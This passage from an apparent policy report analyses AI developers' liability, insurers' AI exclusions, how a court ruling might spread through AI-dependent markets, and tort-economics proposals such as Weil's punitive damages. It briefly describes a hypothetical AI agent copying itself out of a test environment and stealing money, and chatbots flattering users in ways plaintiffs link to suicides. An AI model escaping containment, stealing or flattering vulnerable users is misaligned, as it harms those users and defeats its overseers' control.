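| Catastrophe | $1 trillion | 0.03% | 88% |

The industry could absorb any of the first three losses, even all at once. Cover for losses of that size is scarce because insurers are unwilling to risk enough of the capital they have. Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is literally true only for a far larger loss. Insurers could not devote all their capital to AI, because the same money backs their policies on houses, cars and factories, and regulators would close many insurers long before it ran out.

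The limit on a developer's policy also caps its insurers' losses. An insurer that sells OpenAI a $25 million layer will normally lose no more than $25 million on it, however many people sue. The larger danger to insurers is a fault that leads to claims on thousands of other businesses' policies. If a model caused a $5 million insured loss at each of 10,000 businesses, insurers would owe $50 billion, or about 4% of the industry's capital. Natural catastrophes have cost insurers worldwide more than $100 billion in each of several recent years without causing a general crisis. But an insurer with $3 billion of capital that had sold 1,000 of those policies would owe $5 billion, and without enough reinsurance it would fail.

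### Who carries the loss instead

The exclusions only partly protect insurers from a repeat of asbestos, because some policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The exclusions may also be worth less than insurers hope, because AI injuries appear too soon to bring the 40 years of unforeseen claims that asbestos did.

The insurers' retreat changes little for developers. OpenAI's shareholders already carry nearly all of its liability, since its $300 million of insurance would cover only a small part of any large loss. The retreat matters more to businesses that use the models, because OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. CSIS reports that even large companies accept these terms because they have only a handful of suppliers to choose from.

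A clinic might pay OpenAI $20,000 a year for a model that helps answer patients' questions. Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose and a jury awards the patient $2 million against the clinic. If the clinic's insurance policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer would probably pay. If the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the clinic must pay the award itself and can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI under their contract. If the clinic closes, the patient may get very little. CSIS concludes that the remaining risk falls on small businesses and consumers, who have no contractual claim against the developer. But an injured patient can sue the developer in tort, where the cap in the clinic's contract does not apply. Exclusions therefore give injured people a stronger reason to sue the developer directly, which would add to the claims against the company with the least insurance relative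 to its exposure.

CSIS also warns that AI adoption could come to "a screeching halt" because many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as a forbidden one. If that happened, the withdrawal of cover could itself count as a systemic disruption under the 2009 definition, which includes services that manage risk. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted AI cover and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, but this doesn't show that they would stop using AI without it. OpenAI has kept growing with cover for only a small fraction of its possible losses, and a small business whose policy excludes AI can usually still show a landlord or client that it has liability insurance. Many businesses will probably keep using AI without cover, and some may not notice the exclusion until somebody sues them.

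## Could a liability shock spread through markets that depend on AI?

Insurers carry little of the risk, so shareholders and lenders would bear most of a large award against an AI developer. Damages alone would probably be too small to disturb markets of this size. A ruling could do wider harm if it stopped investors from funding a developer whose purchases other companies rely on to repay their debts, or if it made investors expect less profit from AI in general.

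### How much of the stock market depends on AI

AI-related companies made up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in June 2026. Their share was about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The S&P 500 makes up about half of the world's stock market by value, so its AI companies make up roughly a quarter of the world's.

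That overstates how much of the market's value depends on AI, because the Bank counted the whole value of each company in a group based on the holdings of AI-focused funds. Alphabet, for example, earns most of its money from advertising. But a fall in AI companies' shares might also spread to other companies. The Bank found that, even without the 30 stocks most affected by AI, American shares were about as expensive as at any time since 2007, relative to past earnings and after allowing for interest rates.

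Large share offerings could increase the concentration. Index funds buy a newly listed company once it enters their index, so their customers become exposed to it without choosing to. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November that a wave of large offerings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The Bank of England also sees an advantage in these offerings, because a company that sells shares needs to borrow less. Anthropic's November offering gave it cash to outlast a bad ruling, but also exposed many more people to a fall in the company's value.

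### Debt and circular financing

Falling share prices rarely cause a systemic shock unless heavy borrowing is involved. The dot-com bust, which involved less debt, did less damage to the financial system than the mortgage bust. Until recently, AI companies had borrowed little. At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade (lower-risk) corporate debt, but they issued more than 15% of the new bonds in that market from January to early May 2026.

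In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If you include chip makers and data centre operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

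AI companies with weaker credit ratings have also turned to the debt markets by issuing high-yield bonds. They issued 41% of US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding those that refinanced old debt. The OECD estimated that AI investment's share of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

The Bank also put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this is not an estimate of losses. The total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as ordinary debt. In a typical arrangement, a separate company might borrow to build a data centre, while a hyperscaler signs a long lease and guarantees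 part of the debt. The loan then doesn't appear as the hyperscaler's own, but the hyperscaler may have to pay if the project fails.

Circular financing ties developers to their suppliers even more closely. In these deals, a supplier invests in an AI company or lends to it, and the company spends the money on the supplier's products. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

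Suppose a chip maker makes a deal one-hundredth that size. It puts $3 billion into a developer's shares and lends it $6.5 billion, and the developer promises to buy $14 billion of chips. If the developer runs short of money, the chip maker may lose sales, the value of its shares in the developer and part of its loan at once. Its own shareholders and lenders may have thought of it as a chip maker with many customers and overlooked its large investment in one of them.

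The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing also makes it hard to tell how much demand for AI would exist without such deals. A supplier's sales can look healthy as long as it keeps financing its own customers.

Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that European investors are exposed mainly through bonds that AI companies issue in euros. The ECB doesn't consider euro area banks materially exposed to a fall in AI assets, but the banks have strong links to investment funds and other non-banks, some of which are more vulnerable. The ECB had also warned in May about European exposure to American private credit (Ara, 2026).

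### Do central banks consider liability a trigger?

The Bank of England, the ECB and the IMF do not include a lawsuit or a court ruling among the AI triggers they set out in these assessments. The Bank's July list consists of shortages of inputs such as chips and electricity, slow or expensive adoption, and a loss of outside finance. The same report does mention liability, but only as one of several questions about payments by autonomous agents.

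The ECB worries about disappointing news on AI adoption, financing problems and competition from cheaper models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu describe a scenario in which AI investment and profits falter. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee have also raised AI-related risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

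Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has come closest to naming liability as a risk. On 9 November he said AI investment could threaten stability if markets overvalue its returns, if profits arrive late or if public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A series of verdicts over teenagers' deaths could weaken public trust, but so could the deaths themselves, even if nobody sued.

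Central banks pay much more attention to cyberattacks. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bailey told G20 finance ministers in August that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of these attacks, and that the Financial Stability Board ranked them above every other concern. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control. If agents disabled a large payment system, lawsuits would surely follow, but the attack would already have caused a systemic shock.

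These lists don't mention litigation, but that is weak evidence that it is harmless. The lists are general, and a ruling could do harm through several of the items on them, such as a loss of outside finance. The omission does suggest that nobody at these institutions has published an estimate of what an adverse ruling would do.

### From a court ruling to a data centre's lenders

Suppose California's highest court rules that a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users can be a design defect. Investors had seen a 5% chance that injury claims would eventually cost OpenAI $50 billion, and they now see a 40% chance. With these invented figures, the expected cost rises from $2.5 billion to $20 billion. The ruling would have this effect only if it surprised investors and applied to most pending claims. Investors would also have to believe that many plaintiffs could prove causation, which the ruling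 would not settle.

For the shock to spread, OpenAI's funding would next have to tighten. The extra $17.5 billion is only 1.4% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, so in principle investors should still buy its shares, at a price 1.4% lower. They would refuse only if they could not put a limit on the possible loss or if they expected other investors to refuse. OpenAI still spends far more than it takes in, so today's investors depend on others investing later. The second reason could therefore be enough for a small rise in expected costs to cause a large fall in funding, much as a rumour can start a bank run.

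The chain would probably stop here for Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have enough cash or profits to carry on without new investors.

If OpenAI could not raise the money, it would have to buy less computing power. It could most easily drop purchases that it has planned but not contracted for, which may come to about $100 billion of its $856 billion plan. To cut more, it would have to renegotiate with suppliers or default. Total demand would fall only if no other company wanted the capacity, and at present another company probably would. Anthropic has recently had to rent extra capacity at short notice, and in July the Bank of England noted that even older AI chips were scarce.

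Suppliers would lower their forecasts if OpenAI accounted for a large part of their expected growth and they could not replace that business. Circular deals would make the effect worse, because some suppliers own part of OpenAI as well as selling to it. The hyperscalers might then cut their own orders for chips and buildings. The Bank warns that these links make it more likely that expected earnings would fall sharply across many AI companies.

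Data centre lenders would lose money only after the owners had lost theirs. A data centre worth $10 billion might be financed with $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its owners. If its tenant, an AI developer, stopped paying rent, a new tenant paid 10% less and the building's value fell by the same proportion, to $9 billion, the owners would lose half their stake and the debt would still be fully covered. If the rent and the value fell by 40%, the owners would lose everything and the debt would exceed the building's value by $2 billion, a quarter of what the lenders are owed. A hyperscaler that had guaranteed the lease might have to make up the difference.

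Lenders have often financed data centres with debt that lasts more than ten years, but an older centre that cannot support the latest chips may lose its value much sooner. The chips themselves are even riskier collateral because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. JP Morgan estimates that they may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years.

Even these losses would be systemic only if the lenders cut credit to other borrowers. The IMF's findings on this are less reassuring than the ECB's. In the IMF's adverse scenario for the world economy, banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. Private credit funds have also promised to lend to many companies on demand. If those companies all asked for money during a slump, the funds might run short of cash and lend less to others.

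The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of the five steps, from higher expected costs to lenders' losses, had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance, rising to about 33% if each step had an 80% chance. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why market conditions matter so much. A slump makes every step more likely at once, so the same ruling could do far more damage than in a boom, when investors keep providing money and rivals rent the spare capacity.

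### Damages compared with an order to change the product

As the earlier estimate of OpenAI's lost revenue showed, an order to withdraw or redesign a product can cost a developer more than damages, and the loss recurs every year. The developer may also have less time to prepare, because it can delay paying damages by posting an appeal bond, whereas an injunction usually takes effect immediately unless a court suspends it. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but generally not an order to stop doing something.

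The painkiller Vioxx illustrates the difference between the effects of lost sales and of lawsuits. On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and its shares fell by about 27%, or roughly $27 billion. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million in the first Vioxx trial, and the shares fell by about 8%, or $5 billion. Investors were clearly thinking of the thousands of other claims. Merck settled most of those in 2007 for $4.85 billion, and an appeals court threw out the Texas verdict in 2008. Part of the first fall also reflected expected lawsuits, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the lost sales.

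Most orders against a chatbot would be less disruptive than the withdrawal of Vioxx, because a developer can change software without taking it off the market. Developers replace their models often, and an order to fix one that few people still use would cost almost nothing. Age checks or limits on long conversations would not affect most business customers. A ban on features that keep people using the product, such as memory, would cost more.

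The effect on the wider market depends most on whether competitors must make the same change. If a court restricted only ChatGPT, many users would move to Claude or Gemini, and data centres would stay busy. Restrictions on every developer could reduce total demand for computing power. After Meta's settlement with the states, shares in Snap fell even though Meta's rose, apparently because investors expected Snap to face similar limits.

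### How lawsuits move share prices

Economists measure the effect of a lawsuit with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return that the day's market would predict:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily return when the market is flat, which is close to zero. If a share with a β of 1.2 falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the fall. The remaining fall of 1.8 points is the abnormal return.

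*The Shareholder Wealth Implications of Corporate Lawsuits* (Bhagat, Bizjak and Coles, 1998) applied this method to American suits from the early 1980s. Defendants lost about 1% of their market value on average when news of a suit appeared, and about 1.5% in product liability cases. Companies closer to bankruptcy lost more. A loss of 1.5% would be about $19 billion for a company worth $1.25 trillion. That is probably far too high for a typical suit against OpenAI, because the companies in the study were much smaller, so a given claim was a larger share of their value.

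A judgment can also destroy value instead of just transferring it. Cutler and Summers (1988) studied Texaco's dispute with Pennzoil in *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress*. The companies' combined value fell by $3.4 billion during the dispute and recovered $2.3 billion when they settled, whereas a pure transfer should have left it about the same. For every dollar that Texaco's shareholders lost, Pennzoil's gained about 17 cents. Cutler and Summers thought the costs of financial distress probably explained much of the difference. An AI developer that relies on new funding could suffer similar losses, although one case cannot show how large they would be.

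Evidence is mixed on whether one company's lawsuits or recalls hurt its rivals. *Shareholder-Initiated Class Action Lawsuits* (Gande and Lewis, 2009) found that when investors sued a company over its disclosures, shares also fell in other companies in the industry that seemed likely to be sued next. Those suits concern misleading statements to shareholders, not injuries. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) reported that drug and car recalls hurt competitors as well as the company responsible. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little sign that they hurt either.

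The Vioxx case suggests that rivals can gain when a defect seems to belong to one product and lose when their own products appear to share it. Pfizer sold Celebrex, a similar drug, and its shares rose slightly on the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, presumably because investors expected patients to switch. In December 2004 a trial linked Celebrex to heart problems too, and Pfizer's shares fell by about 11%.

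Nobody can yet run a good event study on the suits against AI developers. OpenAI, the main defendant, has no publicly traded shares. Google is publicly traded, but a claim over a few deaths is too small to have a detectable effect on the share price of a company that earns about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November.

A large market fall soon after a lawsuit may have another cause. California sued OpenAI on Monday 16 November, and Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value that week. But the Bank of England attributed the recent volatility to doubts about how quickly companies can build data centres and how much their AI investment will earn.

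### Could one precedent affect every developer?

The best reason to fear a wider correction is that AI developers have so much in common. Most offer a general chatbot that remembers personal details, holds conversations of unlimited length and was trained on human ratings to give answers people like. If a court found that combination defective in ChatGPT, lawyers could quickly bring the same claim over Claude or Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so one ruling by the state's highest court would affect the law that governs many of the claims against them.

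Investors would then have to revalue several of the stock market's largest companies at once. AI-related shares make up about half of the S&P 500's value, so if the ruling reduced them all by 10%, the index would fall by about 5% even if nothing else moved. The fall could exceed the likely damages, because investors might take the ruling as a sign that regulators will act, that businesses will hesitate to use AI, or that other shareholders are about to sell.

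Borrowing would add to the selling. The Bank of England reported in July that hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trading had grown by about 40% in a year to a record. Some ordinary investors also hold leveraged funds, which aim to double an index's daily return. Such a fund with $100 of its investors' money holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, it has $180 of shares and $80 of its investors' money, so it must sell $20 of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio. Leveraged funds in the United States hold about $200 billion of shares, so a 10% fall might force them to sell roughly $20 billion. Those sales would push prices down further, but they would be small relative to the size of the market.

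This argument depends on a broader ruling than courts usually give. A decision about flattery in conversations with teenagers would have little bearing on a model that writes software for a bank. Chip makers are not defendants, and courts in other states could disagree with California's. The ruling would also have to surprise investors, who have known about the suits since 2024.

### Why the loss would probably stay contained

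Courts move slowly enough to give investors a lot of time to adjust. More than two years after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, no injury claim against an AI developer appears to have reached a verdict. A plaintiff who won in 2027 might wait years for the appeals to end. Each hearing gives investors a little more information, so they can lower their valuations gradually. Investors' fears could still halt funding suddenly, even while the cases move slowly.

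The claims are also small compared with ordinary movements in share prices. Nasdaq companies lost $4 trillion in that one week of November, about 235 times Meta's settlement with the states and four times the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the stress test. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing. But the Bank of England found that the fall did little damage to other markets, and prices partly recovered. Shareholders absorbed the loss, much as they did after the dot-com boom.

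A court award differs from a fall in market value because one company must pay it in cash. A $20 billion judgment could bankrupt OpenAI, even though Alphabet's market value can fall by that much without forcing anyone to pay anything. The November sell-off shows that markets can withstand a loss of paper wealth much larger than any likely damages award, but it doesn't show what would happen if a major buyer of computing power failed.

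The Bank of England has modelled a much larger fall. In its July scenario, investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, American shares drop by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay compared with safe government debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, with about half of that fall caused by higher borrowing costs and about 36% by lower share prices. The Bank concluded that British banks could survive this, because they had already passed stress tests with worse economic effects. It judged that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

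That result depends on government bond markets working normally, as they did in the scenario. The Bank warned that the consequences could be more serious if those markets also came under pressure, for example because hedge funds sold government bonds to cover losses on shares. A shock can also count as systemic under the 2009 definition even if banks survive it. In this scenario, a company that had to refinance $100 million of debt would pay $3.5 million more a year, and many businesses might cut back as a result.

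A ruling could cause a shock on that scale only if it changed what investors expect the whole AI industry to earn. Damages for past injuries would rarely do that, but a ruling that made consumer chatbots unprofitable for every developer might, especially if OpenAI were already struggling to raise money.

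## When does the threat of liability make a developer safer?

Liability compensates injured people, and it also gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause should spend money on preventing it, up to the point where further prevention costs more than it saves. That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay, so liability may fail to prevent the accidents people fear most.

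### When a precaution is worth its cost

In the standard economic model, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss if an accident happens, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without the precaution and with it. The precaution is worthwhile for society if B is less than (p₀ − p₁)L, and a company that must pay for L in full faces the same comparison.

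Similar arithmetic applies to a product that injures many people. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 injuries a year, each worth $1 million in damages. A filter that prevents 40 of those injuries and costs $20 million a year is worth buying, but it isn't worth adding a second filter that costs $30 million a year and prevents another 20.

Under the purest form of strict liability, the developer pays for every injury the chatbot causes. The first filter lowers its total bill from $100 million to $80 million, made up of $20 million for the filter and $60 million in damages. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining injuries. If courts accept the first filter as reasonable care, buying it lowers the bill from $100 million to $20 million. The developer buys the filter under both rules, but it has a much stronger reason to do so under negligence.

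Negligence does less than strict liability to discourage a product that nobody should sell. Suppose the chatbot's only benefit is the $50 million a year it earns the developer. The filter costs $20 million a year and the remaining injuries cost $60 million, so society would be better off without the chatbot. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both, lose $30 million a year and withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence, a developer that installed the filter would not have to pay for the remaining injuries, so it would make $30 million a year and keep selling. Design claims against chatbots often work more like negligence than like this pure form of strict liability.

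### What changes when a company cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses companies and individuals whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they lose everything in either case.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The developer has $100 billion to lose.

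| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Developer, strict liability | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer, negligence | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

The precaution saves society twice what it costs, but the developer declines it under either rule. It would take the precaution under strict liability only if it had more than $500 billion to lose, and under negligence only if it had more than $250 billion to lose. Shavell shows more generally that negligence leads companies to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does.

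A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause may also take on an activity it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a developer might release a model that it would have held back if it had to pay for the worst outcome.

An opposing effect is that victims effectively pay part of the cost of safety, because they can no longer collect the money a company spends on it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard but notes that it matters little for rare disasters. In the example, victims would otherwise collect the $5 billion only if the catastrophe happened, so at a 1% chance the company's discount is worth $50 million.

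Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with AI developers' incentives. The basic model counts only a company's current assets and ignores the future profits that its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout also concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay $20 billion but that many start-ups could not. Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any company can buy, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. Almost none of the developers could pay $1 trillion.

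The point about future profits is stronger. If OpenAI reached the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking, its shareholders would have more than $1 trillion to lose, and the precaution would save them the full $10 billion. But that incentive disappears if the valuation collapses. A developer about to run out of money has little to lose and may take a chance on a risky release, so a funding crisis could make it less careful as well as less able to pay.

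### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes in advance

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to collect compensation. Weil proposes that juries award punitive damages in smaller cases where a system's failure revealed a risk of something far worse. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of a test environment and steals $10 million before engineers stop it. Under this proposal, the developer would owe the $10 million plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

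In the $1 trillion example, the developer ignores the $900 billion of harm beyond its assets. The expected value of that harm is $18 billion a year without the precaution and $9 billion with it. If one such near miss reached a court each year, juries could add those amounts as punitive damages. The precaution would then save the developer $9 billion in punitive damages as well as the original $1 billion. That equals the full $10 billion it saves society, so the developer would take the precaution.

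Weil gave the details in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The award would depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer created and how far measures against the smaller harm would also have reduced that risk. Courts would first assume a low limit on what is insurable, perhaps $10 billion, and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more cover. Weil thinks the main advantage of liability over detailed regulation is that the government does not need to know how to make a model safe. An unsure developer could decide for itself to wait six months for better tools.

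The hardest part would be proving the size of a risk that never materialised. Weil imagines a system with one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, a figure US regulators use, the total is about $81 billion, and extinction accounts for nearly 99% of it. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, the total would fall to about $1.1 billion.

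Weil replies that juries would decide what the developer should have believed about one system when releasing it, and would not have to settle the general debate about AI and extinction. The way the system failed would be evidence. Juries already set damages for pain, with experts arguing on each side. Weil says juries' errors would not matter much as long as they were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

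That reply works better for small awards than for very large ones. A developer pays an award that is too low in full, but pays only part of one that exceeds its assets, so the errors do not cancel out. Rare near misses cause a similar problem. If one happened only once every ten years, the award without the precaution would have to be $180 billion, more than the $100 billion the developer in the example has.

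US law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. A state legislature could change that requirement, but not the constitutional limits. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, so the theft of $10 million would support less than $100 million, not $18 billion. The court has let juries consider potential as well as actual harm, which gives Weil some support. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

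Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that the awards would send developers a confusing signal. A developer might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research. It might also prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits but leave the larger danger in place. For instance, it might train agents not to steal but fail to fix whatever let them escape. Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes allowing punitive damages only as far as the most cost-effective measures against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would then have to judge a difficult engineering question as well as the probability of disaster.

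### Does product liability add anything for ordinary injuries?

Some economists doubt that lawsuits improve safety much, even for injuries that companies can easily pay for. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that makers of widely sold products already have two strong reasons to be careful: customers stop buying products they think are dangerous, and regulators set safety rules. Liability improves safety only if it adds to the effect of these incentives, and the few studies of widely sold products at the time had found no measurable addition.

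The cost, by contrast, is large. On average, the two sides spend more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. In asbestos litigation, claimants kept less than half of the money spent. Many victims also have health insurance that would have paid some of their bills anyway. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for AI could raise people's total insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth to them, because it would duplicate cover they already have.

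Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the critics demand a standard of proof that almost no area of law could meet. The studies were few and crude, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. One study that Polinsky and Shavell cite concluded that liability had contributed to safer cars. Goldberg and Zipursky also think the critics trust markets and regulators too easily. Customers may learn about a defect only after it has hurt many people, as happened with Firestone tyres, and regulators often lack money or independence. Lawsuits also uncover facts that later reach newspapers and regulators, so markets and regulation might work less well without them.

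Whether the threat of liability makes an AI developer safer probably depends on the type of injury. Developers compete to make their models more accurate, so they would work on reducing false answers even if nobody could sue. Competition gives them much less reason to remove a feature that users enjoy, such as the flattery that many plaintiffs blame for delusions and suicides. Regulation does not yet make up for this. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), California's main law on advanced AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million, which is trivial for OpenAI.

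Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability when a product harms strangers, because people who never bought it cannot punish its maker by taking their business elsewhere. Most of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in that position, and OpenAI would lose few customers even if all the plaintiffs cancelled any accounts they have.

### Delay, rivals, untraceable harm and written warnings

A company that could pay damages may still ignore them if they are distant. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 billion payment due in 20 years is worth about $149 million today. The executives who could have prevented the harm may have left by then. Even when an injury appears quickly, litigation can delay payment for years. A start-up that must satisfy new investors every year may care little about a verdict three years away.

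Competition makes this worse. Trout argues that for many AI start-ups the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind rivals, not a rare and uncertain disaster. If waiting six months for better safety tools cost OpenAI a tenth of its forecast revenue for 2027, it would lose $10.5 billion in sales. Liability can counter this pressure if every rival is exposed to liability, because each then has a reason to wait. It works poorly if one rival is nearly bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts.

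Developers may also neglect safety research because its results are easy to copy. Suppose a project costs $300 million and would save each of five developers $100 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but none has a reason to pay for the project alone.

Some victims never sue because they do not know what harmed them or cannot prove it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem of "disappearing defendants" from inability to pay, because a rich company can escape liability too. If only one victim in four can trace an injury to a developer, the developer pays for only a quarter of the harm and takes too little care. In theory, courts could correct this by awarding four times the damages in the cases that reach them. This is a standard economic argument for punitive damages, which Weil's proposal extends from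 harms that nobody traces to harms that nobody could pay for. Multiplying damages would not help if no victim could ever trace the harm from an open-weight model running on a private computer to the model's publisher.

Liability can even discourage a company from looking for danger. The new Tumbler Ridge suits rely heavily on an allegation that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police. If OpenAI had never reviewed flagged accounts, the plaintiffs would have had no such recommendation to cite. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise its staff to run fewer tests, or to discuss the results without writing them down. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but that rule does not cover warnings written before the injury.

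Stricter liability would weaken a developer's motive to stay silent about problems, because a plaintiff would not have to prove what the company knew. Knowledge would still matter for punitive damages. But ignorance is a poor defence if a jury thinks a careful developer would have tested for the problem, and a company that stops looking for problems will probably injure more people.

### When insurers improve safety

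Insurance can make a developer more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that could cover the whole $1 trillion loss in the earlier example would have to charge $20 billion a year without the precaution and $10 billion with it, before expenses. If the insurer could check whether the developer had taken the precaution, it could offer the lower price, and the developer would gladly spend $5 billion on the precaution to save $10 billion in premiums. If it could not check, it would have to charge the same price either way, and the precaution would save the developer nothing. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that whether compulsory insurance improves care also depends on whether insurers can observe precautions.

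No insurer sells anything close to a $1 trillion policy. If the developer added $20 billion of accurately priced cover to its own $100 billion, the precaution would save it $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion, still far less than the $5 billion cost. The developer also has little reason to buy such cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

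Insurers can check some precautions much more easily than others. Shavell contrasts safety equipment, which an inspector can see, with how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. For a chatbot, an insurer could confirm that an age check exists, but it would struggle to tell whether a team had rushed its safety tests before a release. The insurer would also have to repeat these checks whenever the developer changed the model.

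An inspection also has to be worth its cost to the insurer. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of a claim that exhausts $300 million of cover, and a thorough inspection would halve that chance. A single insurer providing all the cover would save $6 million a year on average. If twelve insurers provided $25 million each, each would save only $500,000 a year and would prefer that another insurer pay for the inspection. This is one reason Trout favours a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from a larger role for insurers.

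Insurers have sometimes raised safety standards. For example, car insurers crash-tested vehicles before the government did. Cyber insurers' worries also helped make multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, a standard precaution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But an insurer profits when fewer claims succeed, even if just as many people are injured. Trout cites research in which insurers coached employers mainly on how to avoid discrimination suits, and in which lawyers brought in through cyber insurance hid damaging information. Insurers competing for market share may also set prices too low or accept a completed checklist instead of inspecting. Clear and strict liability makes legal manoeuvres less useful, which gives insurers more reason to prevent injuries.

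Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts ruled that developers owed nothing for suicides, an insurer would have no reason to charge less to a developer that worked to prevent them.

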